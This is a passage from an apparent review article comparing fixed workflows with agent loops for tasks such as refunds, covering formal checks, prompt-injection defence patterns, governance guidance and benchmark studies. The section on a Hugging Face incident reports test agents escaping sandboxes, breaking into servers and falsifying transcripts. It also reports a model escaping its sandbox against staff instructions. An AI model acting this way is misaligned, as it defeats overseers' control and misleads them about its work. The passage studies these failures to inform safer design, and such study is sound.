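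It is hard to tell how well any of these methods work over years of use. Testing is the largest topic in the 355 papers that Ge and colleagues reviewed, but they found much less evidence from systems in sustained operation than from controlled evaluations.

### What a formal check proves

Tests can reveal errors but can't prove that none remain. A formal check can prove certain properties of every path at once if the developer has written the paths down. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a workflow's graph of steps and connections from its code and examines it without running the system. The software looks for dead ends and for steps from which a run can never finish. To check that a person approves every payment, it deletes all the human approval steps from the graph and looks for a remaining route from the start to the payment tool. If it finds one, it prints the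 path that avoids approval.

The check took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps. Xavier and colleagues tried it on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found structural defects in five, and ten had no human approval step. It also caught a missing review that ten random simulated runs of the same workflow had not exposed. These results show that the software can find such faults, but not how common they are in real systems.

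The software may also report paths that can't occur, because it ignores the conditions on each branch. In one framework, it identifies approval steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would miss a step called "manager_review". More importantly, the check covers only the order of the steps. It could prove that the refund workflow always classifies a message before paying, but not that the label is correct. *Lean4Agent* (2026) raises the same objection to checks based on a workflow's structure, and adds that current models rarely make structural mistakes.

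A free agent loop would fail such a check, since the model can call the payment tool in its first turn. To prove anything about the order of an agent's actions, the developer has to restrict them in code. In Sikaroudi's *Concordat* software, the developer specifies which tools are available in each state of a conversation. In his refund example, the agent can propose a refund only after verifying the customer's identity, and a person must approve it before the shop pays. When the developer defines these rules, the software checks them, including whether every state can lead to an end. During a run, it offers the model only the tools the current state permits.

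In the airline tests, agents restricted in this way never changed a booking without a "yes". This result was guaranteed, because the restriction and the test both defined consent as a message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Sikaroudi points out that "yes, but not that one" would also count as consent.

In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) present software that generates a program for each agent in a multi-agent system from one description of who sends what to whom. They prove that the generated programs can't deadlock, or get stuck waiting for one another's messages. A proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof, has checked this result. The guarantee doesn't cover the correctness of the models' answers, the tools' results or the task as a whole.

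The proof also doesn't show whether the description is what the developer needed. In one of the paper's examples, a human reviews a plan while another agent carries it out without waiting for the review. A refund system built that way could pay before the clerk objected, and the proof would still be valid.

If a written policy is mistranslated into formal rules, a system can follow those rules correctly and break the policy. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) identify turning policies into formal rules as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the right meaning.

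Enforcing a correct rule doesn't guarantee a good result. Dantas and colleagues discuss one study in which a system blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their main findings as very low, and this one rests on a single study. Sikaroudi's restrictions had a much milder effect. The restricted Haiku agent passed 105 of 128 runs and the unrestricted one passed 112, a difference that could be due to chance. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the unrestricted agent passed, the restricted agent had kept asking for a "yes" and then transferred the customer to a person.

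## Safety: what a fixed path prevents and what it does not

A shop might accept a workflow that settles fewer requests if the workflow were safer. The argument that it is safer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system can do harm only if it can reach a harmful action.
2. Fixed control flow limits which actions the system can reach, and in what order.
3. Fixed control flow therefore limits the harm from a model's errors, from prompt injection, and from a model that pursues aims nobody gave it.

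### What harm the refund desk can do

Whether an action is harmful depends on its inputs. A call to `pay_refund` can be right for one order and wrong for another, so the developer needs to know which tools the system has and also who can receive money, how much and how often. Messages can do harm too. If the system wrongly tells a customer that she has no claim, she loses what she paid for her kettle, and a reply that includes another customer's address leaks personal data.

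The first premise leaves out harm from inaction. Suppose a customer mentions that her kettle gave her an electric shock. The refund chain labels the message "damaged goods", pays her and closes the case. Each of these actions is correct, but nobody warns the other buyers. A developer who removes actions from a system to make it safer can make this kind of harm more likely.

The second premise holds for the order of the steps. The chain can't pay before the gate, and in one run it pays at most once, at the price in the shop's records. If the most expensive product costs 400 euros, a run of the chain can lose at most 400 euros. The agent loop allows 20 turns, so with a payment tool that accepts up to 100 euros per call, a run could lose 2,000 euros. But if the tool pays each of the customer's orders at most once, at the recorded price, the agent's worst loss for a customer with one order is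 the same as the chain's. The tool can therefore provide most of the protection in this example, in either design.

A fixed path also doesn't ensure that the values passed between steps are correct. Suppose the shop adds a step for customers whose cards have expired, where a model extracts a bank account number from the message. If the model picks the wrong number, because it misread the message or followed an instruction in a forwarded email, the code pays the wrong person even though every step ran in the right order.

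The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, defines an agent's action-space as the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. It defines autonomy as how far the agent can decide how to act toward a goal. Writing the steps into code reduces autonomy but may leave the action-space as large as before. A workflow that can send any sum to any account can lose the shop a great deal of money through one corrupted value, whereas a read-only agent that searches orders and drafts replies for a clerk can't lose any directly.

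The conclusion is therefore stronger for some causes of harm than for others. A fixed path doesn't prevent a model from misreading a message, but it limits the effects. In the refund chain, a model with aims of its own could mislabel claims, but it couldn't look for other tools or keep working after the run ended. Protection against prompt injection depends on when the system reads the untrusted text.

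### Choosing the actions before reading

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker may mislead the model. Training a model to resist injected instructions, or screening its input with another model, makes attacks harder but does not guarantee that they fail. The researchers note that a comparable weakness in image recognition remains unsolved after more than a decade of work. They therefore want the surrounding system to ensure that untrusted text, once a model has read it, cannot trigger any harmful action.

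One of their examples is an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before it opens the calendar, it commits to reading today's entries and sending an email to the boss's address. If a stranger has put an instruction into a calendar entry, the instruction can change what the email says, but it can't add another action or change the address, because the assistant fixed the actions and the address before it read the entry.

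That design is plan-then-execute, which Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend for security. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it as one of six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The choice from the list, if the request itself is untrusted |
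| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its actions before it reads outside data | The inputs to the planned actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The values that the tools receive |
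| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query or action | The query or action itself |

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, lets a model with tools use information that it must not read. At the refund desk, a separate model could read a message and find the order number, which ordinary software would store under a name such as `ORDER`. The model with the tools would request a search for `ORDER` without seeing the number, and the software would fill it in when the search runs. CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, extends this with the code-then-execute pattern, in which a model writes a complete program that calls tools and uses separate model calls to handle untrusted text.

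Plan-then-execute helps the refund desk less, because the planner has to read the customer's message before making the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation for a customer service chatbot. Context minimisation would also improve the refund chain. The chain's last step gives the model the customer's message again, so a manipulative message could make the reply promise more than the shop has paid. If that step received only the product and the amount, the model wouldn't see any instructions from the customer, but it also couldn't respond to the customer's remark that the kettle was a wedding present.

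All six patterns make a system somewhat less useful, since they work by preventing it from solving arbitrary tasks. If a courier's damage report isn't allowed to influence the plan, the system can't adapt the plan to what the report says. A program that the model writes for one request can include branches, such as asking the customer which kettle she means if the search returns two orders. But the model has to think of each branch before it sees the results, just as a workflow's developer does. Agents rarely finished their tasks safely under the blocking system that Dantas and colleagues discuss, which suggests that the loss of usefulness can be large.

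Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the patterns to ten example systems. Four of the six patterns seemed usable for an assistant that organises files on a computer, but they recommend only the dual LLM pattern for a software engineering agent. That agent's next step often depends on text it has just read, such as an error message or the documentation for someone else's code, so a plan made beforehand would help little.

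Three of the patterns let the model choose the steps, as long as it chooses them before reading untrusted text. A coded workflow can offer less protection than these if it lets untrusted text determine an important decision. In a router, a stranger's message determines which branch runs, so if one branch pays out money, the message has some influence over the payment. To assess this threat, a developer should ask which decisions the system makes after reading untrusted text and what the worst available choice is.

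### The objection to full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues make a broader case that covers ordinary errors and loss of human control as well as attacks. They collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks by the values affected, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value, they considered what happens as the model controls more of the program. An inaccurate model that can call tools may call the wrong one. If it also works in several steps, its errors can compound. If it can write and run any code, Mitchell and colleagues see no limit to what could result.

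"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that a system free to write and run its own code could override human control. The paper favours semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. It also expects misplaced trust to make other harms worse, as when a user gives an agent confidential files and an attacker then takes over the agent.

Their review is an ethical analysis and doesn't measure how often systems at each level cause harm. Its conclusion doesn't settle the choice at the refund desk, because an agent with four tools and a turn limit counts as semi-autonomous. Their broader claim, that risk rises as people give up control, favours the workflow. That claim seems right if the two designs have the same permissions, but it can be wrong when the permissions differ, as with the read-only agent and the workflow that can pay anyone.

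Defenders of agents can point out that a fixed path can do harm in cases its developers didn't foresee, such as that of the customer with the electric shock. An agent might have told a clerk about her, but it might also have missed the danger, so her case doesn't show that agents are safer. The shop could also add a step to its fixed path that alerts a person whenever a customer mentions an injury.

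A fixed workflow also applies a bad rule to everyone. If the code counts the 30 days from dispatch instead of delivery, it refuses every customer who writes in the last few days allowed. An agent may make as many mistakes, but they are less likely to affect the same group. The workflow's error is easier to correct, though, because one edit fixes it for all later customers. Even a rule that works as intended can be unfair, for example to a customer who spent those 30 days in hospital. Mitchell and colleagues mostly treat inconsistency as a risk of agents, but they accept that treating everyone the same can disadvantage people who need more help.

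Reliable systems may also make their reviewers careless. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. A clerk who has approved 300 correct refunds in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. A workflow's regularity could therefore weaken its human approval step.

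The available evidence is about agents, though, and suggests that they have the problem too. MDDI links greater automation bias to more capability and autonomy. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. But they found its code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The study included no fixed workflows, so it can't show which design makes reviewers more careless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. That could happen with either design, but fatigue doesn't affect a coded check of the delivery date.

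### What official guidance recommends

Singapore's government published its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and revised it in May. In the first version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) assesses an agent's risk by the scope of its actions, whether people can reverse them, and its autonomy, and advises organisations to set limits at the planning stage. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, those limits include making agents follow standard operating procedures in process-driven tasks and giving them only the tools they need.

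So the guidance recommends fixed procedures as a safeguard for some tasks, alongside other measures, but it doesn't clearly recommend fixed workflows. In the May version, IMDA explains that detailed instructions and a procedure limit the decisions an agent can make at each stage. But an organisation could follow this advice with a well-written prompt and still have an agent that sometimes pays before it checks the policy. The May version also adds an overview that distinguishes structural and rule-based controls from controls in the prompt, which should help organisations notice the difference.

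IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible or high-stakes actions, because continuous oversight becomes impractical at scale. It also recommends regular audits of whether the approval still works. An organisation can monitor how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. If a clerk approves every refund within two seconds, the shop probably has no real check. A system that delivers a procedure step by step can also leave a record for such an audit.

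The framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Singapore's cyber security agency, CSA, also suggests that people who run such systems map out an agent's workflow to find where an attacker could get in. This is much easier if code fixes the route, because the map of a free agent loop has to show what each tool can do at any moment.

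### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in software. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on sandboxes to contain the agents.

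The sandboxes failed to contain the agents, which used an internal service for software packages to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report. They found login credentials that other people had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

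Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack. It also describes agents that joined the attack after identifying it in their recorded reasoning as outside their task. The researchers had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The tested agents had also falsified small passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated.

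Both reports trace the behaviour to the pursuit of a passing score, a more ordinary cause than a model having long-held aims of its own. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents already had the flag but predicted that the scorer would reject it because they hadn't obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained it, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

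Impossible tasks played a large part. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. They rarely gave up, and OpenAI says their tasks lacked a safe exit.

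The incident weakens the second premise of the safety argument, because a limit on actions is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. The agents could run their own programs from a command line, so a list of their tools would have shown little about what they could do. An agent that has only `search_orders` and three other single-purpose tools can do far less. By Mitchell and colleagues' definition, the ExploitGym agents became fully autonomous when they got past OpenAI's constraints.

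### Whether a workflow was a real alternative

A fixed workflow could hardly have replaced the agents in ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can work out the steps itself. If OpenAI had written the steps into code, the test would have measured its programmers' skill instead. Any organisation that wants a model to solve problems nobody has solved before is in much the same position.

OpenAI could still have used code to control more of the agents' environment. Code can set a budget for reasoning, cut off the network and stop a run when an agent leaves its sandbox. It can also accept "this task can't be solved" as a valid result. OpenAI's staff did have a chance to intervene on 27 June, when an alert led them to agents that were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. Under the company's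 new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also reports that its production software and system prompt can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. The model still chooses its own steps in that setting. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it has tuned its monitors on this kind of behaviour since then. If the company's own estimates are roughly right, most of the available protection came from containment and monitoring. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

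An earlier event in the technical report is closer to office work. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet with information from linked files, but it couldn't open them because it had no internet access. After trying for a long time to work around this, it tried and failed to get online through the package service. A few lines of ordinary code could have prevented this by checking that the files were available before calling the model, and reporting a missing input if they weren't. A company that fills in such spreadsheets every week could write most of the remaining steps into code as well.

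OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes related problems with a model that can work for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them. As in a prompt injection, the model obeyed text in its working material over its user's instruction, although nobody had attacked the system.

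OpenAI also found that a series of steps can add up to something its staff wouldn't approve, even if each step looks acceptable. This is a problem for gates inside tools, which check one action at a time. A payment tool with a 100-euro limit would allow ten refunds of 90 euros to the same person unless it also tracked earlier refunds. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can stop it. The company then replayed some of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed ones to be minor, but gives no figures.

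It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Without the total number of runs, this count doesn't give a rate, and it can't show how workflows would have done on the same jobs. A refund agent with four narrow tools and 20 turns can do far less than a thousand agents with command lines and very large reasoning budgets.

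The problem of impossible tasks does apply to the refund desk. If the stopping rule didn't include handing the claim to a clerk, an agent that couldn't find the order would have no correct way to stop. It would have to refuse or pay the claim without knowing whether it was valid, or keep trying until it ran out of turns.

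## Experiments that ran both designs on the same tasks

Fixed control flow makes a system easier to test and limits some kinds of harm, but developers also need to know whether it lowers the quality of the work. Several research teams have compared systems that give the model different amounts of freedom. In 2024, a fixed pipeline repaired software better than the open-source agents available at the time. Two years later, a model with its whole procedure in the prompt did better than the same model under an orchestrator. However, a small model did better when it received its procedure one step at a time. Much of this disagreement arises because the teams meant different things by a fixed design.

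### Repairing software

In *Agentless* (2024), Xia, Deng and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign questioned whether software repair needed an agent. They built a pipeline that runs three phases in a fixed order, so the model never decides which phase comes next. In the first phase, the model picks suspicious files from a list of the project's files, then narrows its search to particular functions and finally to the lines that need editing. In the second, it writes several candidate patches. In the third, it writes tests that reproduce the reported fault, and code runs them with the project's existing tests to choose a patch.

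The pipeline fixed 96 (32 percent) of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from Python projects, at a cost of 70 cents per problem. No open-source agent at the time fixed more. OpenAI used the pipeline to show the coding ability of its GPT-4o and o1 models.

Xia and colleagues argued that agents did worse because the models of the day weren't yet capable enough to choose their own steps. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, call its tools incorrectly, and build on misleading information instead of discarding it. That explanation may well be right, but they compared complete systems, which also differed in their search tools, prompts and ways of choosing a patch. The result showed that a developer could reach the top open-source score without an agent, but not that taking control of the steps away from the model had raised the score.

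Xia and colleagues read through the test's problems and found that 4.3 percent of the descriptions contained the exact fix, 10 percent left out critical information, and 5 percent suggested a misleading solution. Every system faced the same problems, so these faults probably affected the scores more than the ranking. OpenAI later released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people selected to avoid similar faults.

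Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Meta, built PatchPilot, a fixed pipeline that improves a failed patch instead of starting again. It cost less than a dollar per problem, and its results were more stable than those of OpenHands, a leading open-source agent. They chose a fixed pipeline for its cost and stability, but accepted that an agent might reach a higher best score because it can adapt its steps to each problem. They recommended agents to anyone whose main goal was the score.

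Scores have since more than doubled. *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that solved 374 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 74.8 percent. The team at Fujitsu used an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on the company's own machines. The system made eight attempts at each problem and ran each attempt's patch against the tests from the other attempts. Single attempts solved about 67 to 69 percent of the problems. The agent solved 234 problems in all eight attempts and 408 in at least one, so its success varied between attempts on more than a third of the problems.

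Kozuchi is a hybrid in which the model chooses its own actions in a loop within each of eight phases, but the developers set which phases can follow which. Bahrami and colleagues added this structure because free-running agents skipped the step of reproducing the bug, investigated the same code again, or changed code they hadn't understood. They didn't run the agent without the phases, so it's unclear from the score whether the phases helped.

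The rise from 32 to 74.8 percent therefore combines a newer model, more freedom within each phase, repeated attempts and a different set of problems. Newer models may also have been trained on some of the fixes, since the problems come from public projects. Agent loops on current models almost certainly repair more software than Agentless did in 2024, but to find out how much of the gain comes from the design, someone would have to run the old pipeline on a new model.

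### The whole procedure in the prompt, or an orchestrator

Dennis and colleagues used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in both designs. Most of them work for the company i14, and Dennis is also at the University of Melbourne. They ran 1,200 simulated conversations, 200 for each design on each of three procedures. Claude Sonnet also simulated the customers and scored each conversation from one to five on five criteria. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure if it scored three or less for task success, which measures whether the agent brought the procedure to a proper end.

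| Procedure | Failures with the whole procedure in the prompt | Failures under the LangGraph orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 steps) | 11.5% | 24.0% |
| Zoom technical support (14 steps) | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Insurance claims (55 steps) | 5.0% | 17.0% |

The prompt version also had the higher average on all five criteria for all three procedures. A model may give higher scores to text from the same model family, so the team had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score every conversation again. The prompt version was still significantly ahead in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and the orchestrator was significantly ahead in none. But the gap in task success shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 points for travel and from 0.36 to 0.17 for insurance, and the prompt version's lead in naturalness almost disappeared. Dennis and colleagues give failure rates only for the Claude judge, and those rates may exaggerate the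 difference.

One of their published examples of a poor conversation is also doubtful. A simulated customer wants to take three friends to Spain and gives her budget as 2,600 euros in total for the four of them. The orchestrated agent agrees that boutique hotels will be difficult, and she then objects that she meant 2,600 euros each. The conversation scored two for task success. Dennis and colleagues blame the orchestrator for losing information between steps, but in the published excerpt the customer contradicts herself. The example shows that the simulated customer's mistakes can count against the agent, though a single case doesn't overturn a result from 1,200 conversations.

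The failure rates also depend heavily on which scores the researchers counted as failures. In a companion paper, *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran the same travel procedure on a model with only 3 billion parameters, using its own orchestrator. The small model failed in 4.5 percent of conversations, while the far more capable Sonnet failed in 24 percent under LangGraph. Yet the small model had the lower average score for task success, 3.93 against 4.17. If the judge gave only whole-number scores, the small model's failure rate and average together imply that it scored exactly four in at least 88 percent of its conversations. Sonnet's scores were more spread out, with many fives and many failures. If the researchers had also counted a four as a failure, the small model would have had a far higher failure rate than Sonnet.

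The companion paper mainly proposes training the procedure into a small model, so that the model needs neither an orchestrator nor a long prompt. On the travel procedure, the trained model averaged slightly higher on all five criteria than the same small model under an orchestrator. In insurance, a trained model with 8 billion parameters failed in 9 percent of conversations, a rate between those of Sonnet with the full prompt and Sonnet under LangGraph. The team estimates that its trained models cost 128 to 462 times less per conversation than Sonnet with the full prompt. Changing the procedure requires retraining the model, which takes 30 to 50 minutes.

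### A procedure released one step at a time

Unlike the conversations in those tests, the tasks Schabert and Peters used require outside tools. They checked which tools each run called as well as its final answer. Schabert works for Amazon Web Services, which sells access to all four models in the study, and Peters works at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. Their tasks come from SOP-Bench, a collection of business procedures with simulated tools, such as classifying dangerous goods or verifying a business customer. In 15,475 trials, a model either had the whole procedure in its prompt or received it one step at a time from a server.

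A run counted as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the tools the researchers expected the task to need. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that both followed the procedure and ended in a correct answer.

| Model | Runs that followed the procedure, prompt → step by step | Grounded accuracy, prompt → step by step | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
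| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Step-by-step delivery almost eliminated ungrounded answers, which fell from between 2.1 and 4.5 percent of runs to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent. The problem was much larger than these averages in one procedure, the verification of business customers. With the full procedure in the prompt, 31 to 49 percent of each model's correct answers came from runs that had skipped the prescribed checks, which a bank could not have detected from accuracy alone. With step-by-step delivery, the share was zero for the three larger models and 8 percent for Ministral.

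Ministral, the smallest model, gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy. A fall in ungrounded correct answers offset about two thirds of that gain, so its overall accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. The three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of overall accuracy. Some of the correct answers they lost had come from shortcuts that happened to work, but GLM 5 also lost 2.9 points of grounded accuracy.

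The measure of adherence is lenient. The refund desk has four tools, so an agent that refunded the customer and messaged her without looking up the order or the policy would have called half of them and passed. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the result reversed for the two models that had followed the procedure best. Under step-by-step delivery, GLM 5 fell from 87 to 84 percent and Kimi K2.5 from 89 to 83 percent. They don't consider the stricter measure reliable either, because the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task requires and some runs can properly end early. It is therefore unclear whether the server made the stronger models' runs more complete.

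The effect also varied greatly between procedures. On the procedure for detecting spoofed traffic, DeepSeek's grounded accuracy, the share of cases in which it both followed the procedure and answered correctly, rose from 9 percent with the full prompt to 68 percent. On the procedure for classifying videos, the four models lost an average of 21.6 points. That procedure has many branches and requires looking ahead, which the design prevents.

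Schabert and Peters left one procedure, for inspecting warehouse packages, out of the main results because its simulated barcode tool contradicted the benchmark's answers in 41 percent of cases. In an earlier trial with DeepSeek, the step-by-step version used the tool as instructed and scored 45 percent. The prompt version scored 57 percent by reading the answer from a field in the input rather than using the tool. Choosing a system for a real warehouse by these scores alone would therefore favor the one that skipped the barcode scan.

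The same preliminary trial suggests that the wording of a procedure can matter more than how it is delivered. DeepSeek answered 60.8 percent of tasks correctly with the original text in the prompt. A stricter rewrite raised this to 82.6 percent, but delivering the rewritten steps one at a time lowered it to 78.0 percent. A developer who is unhappy with an agent's accuracy should probably rewrite its instructions before building a server to control the agent.

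The comparison may also favour the step-by-step design slightly. Schabert and Peters corrected faults in several procedures using step records from pilot runs drawn from the same tasks as the final test. The server also gave the model extra instructions with each step that the prompt version didn't receive, such as how to treat an empty tool result.

### Planning everything first, or acting one step at a time

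*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can write a workflow before it sees a case. The team comes from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Workato, a company that sells workflow automation software. In one setting, the model reads a description of a business task and writes a complete program, including branches and loops. The program then runs on several cases without calling the model again. In the other setting, the model works through each case as an agent. At the refund desk, the first setting would mean having a model write the whole refund program once and using that program for every customer.

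Across 650 procedures and 3,220 cases, the agent scored higher than the workflow written in advance with every model. The main score combines whether the run called the right tools correctly and whether it made the right changes to the company's records. The agent led by 40.7 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 8.5 points with Claude Opus 5 using extended reasoning. With Opus 5, the agent scored about 68 percent and the workflow about 60 percent.

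The gap hasn't narrowed steadily, however. It was 15.1 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it grew slightly between two versions of the open-weight model GLM, from 41.5 to 42.9 points. Neither larger models within the same family nor extended reasoning reliably closed the gap.

Many of the planned workflows failed because they couldn't run. GLM-5.2's workflows produced no scorable result in 61 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for Opus 5 with extended reasoning. When Liu and colleagues examined workflows that the models later repaired, most had contained wrong inputs for tools or wrong references to earlier results. A model that plans the whole workflow first has to know what label the order number will have in the search result, while an agent can read the result and copy the number into the payment call. Giving the model the details of the case in advance made almost no difference on average,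 so missing information about the customer wasn't the main difficulty.

Software can detect many of these errors before the workflow runs. In a test with three models, validation messages alone produced about three quarters of the improvement that the models made when they also saw how their workflows ran. Feedback from runs raised the scores of all eight models tested, by 6.2 points on average. The gain was almost the same on cases that the models hadn't received feedback about, which means they had improved the workflows in general and not just for the cases with feedback.

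The agent scored higher but used more resources. In the three models for which Liu and colleagues compared resource use, the agent used 23 times as many model calls per procedure as the workflow and produced 3.6 times as much text per case. The difference in calls grows with each additional case, because the model writes the workflow only once.

The study measures how closely a model can reproduce a fixed workflow in two different ways, on tasks that such a workflow already handles. To define correct behaviour, the researchers ran an existing automation for each procedure and recorded what it did. The original workflow is therefore correct by definition, and an agent that reached the same result with its tools in a different order would lose points. For this reason, the results don't show that agents beat workflows written by people.

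### A fixed workflow without a rival

*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, May 2026) describes a workflow that assigns products to the codes of the Harmonized System, which customs offices around the world use to set duties. The workflow is a reasonable design for a regulated task, but the study doesn't compare it with an agent. The researchers come from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, China's customs administration and the company Nanjing Jiyun Information Technology.

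The workflow has six stages. A model extracts a product's material, form and function, and a search finds about 40 possible headings. Further stages narrow these to ten and then to three, using the official notes that admit or exclude particular goods. The last two stages choose a six-digit code and cite the rules behind it. On 632 products, the first choice matched the benchmark's six-digit code for 64.2 percent, and one of the top three matched for 78.3 percent.

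Zhang and colleagues mention that earlier tests on this benchmark included agents, and that the strongest system reached 46.8 percent. That figure isn't directly comparable with the workflow's score, which is more than 17 points higher. The earlier tests used ten-digit codes, which require several finer distinctions, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run an agent on the six-digit task.

The fixed stages did help Zhang and colleagues locate errors. Of 158 mistakes at the four-digit level, the search had missed the right heading in 35. In another 102, the right heading reached the second ranking stage, but the model ranked a different one above it. One of these cases was a plastic filament for 3D printers, which the official rules classify by form but the workflow classified by material. The researchers use the same product to explain why a single prompt isn't enough for the task. Their workflow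 has a stage for loading the relevant rule, but they found that it didn't present the rule clearly enough.

Zhang and colleagues also suspected that many of the benchmark's labels were wrong. A human expert, helped by a second model, reviewed all 226 disagreements between the workflow and the benchmark. The expert sided with the workflow in 96 cases and with the benchmark in 34, considered 83 arguable, and found faulty data in 13. Counting the 96 and the 13 as not wrong, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the true accuracy is about 85.8 percent. But adding those 109 cases to the 406 matches gives 515 out of 632, or 81.5 percent. This figure is probably still too high, because nobody reviewed the matches, and some of those labels may be wrong too.

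### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies differ in what the developers fixed, in who chose between branches, and in what counted as success.

| Study | What was fixed before the run | Who chose between branches | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Three phases, in code | Code, since the order never changes | The patch passes the tests |
| Dennis and colleagues | A flowchart, in LangGraph | A model, in an extra call | A model's score for the conversation |
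| Schabert and Peters | The order of the steps, on a server | The model, within a step | The right answer, with at least half of the expected tools |
| Liu and colleagues | A whole program, written by a model | Code, from the tools' results | The same actions as an existing workflow |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six stages, in code | Code, since the order never changes | The benchmark's code for the product |

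In the LangGraph version, a model still chose every branch, so the design lacked the reliability of coded conditions. The programs in *AgentOrch* have coded conditions, but no model is available during the run to interpret an unexpected result. Agentless lies between the two, because each phase calls the model again with the results of the earlier phases. A fixed pipeline can therefore win in one study while a fixed program loses in another.

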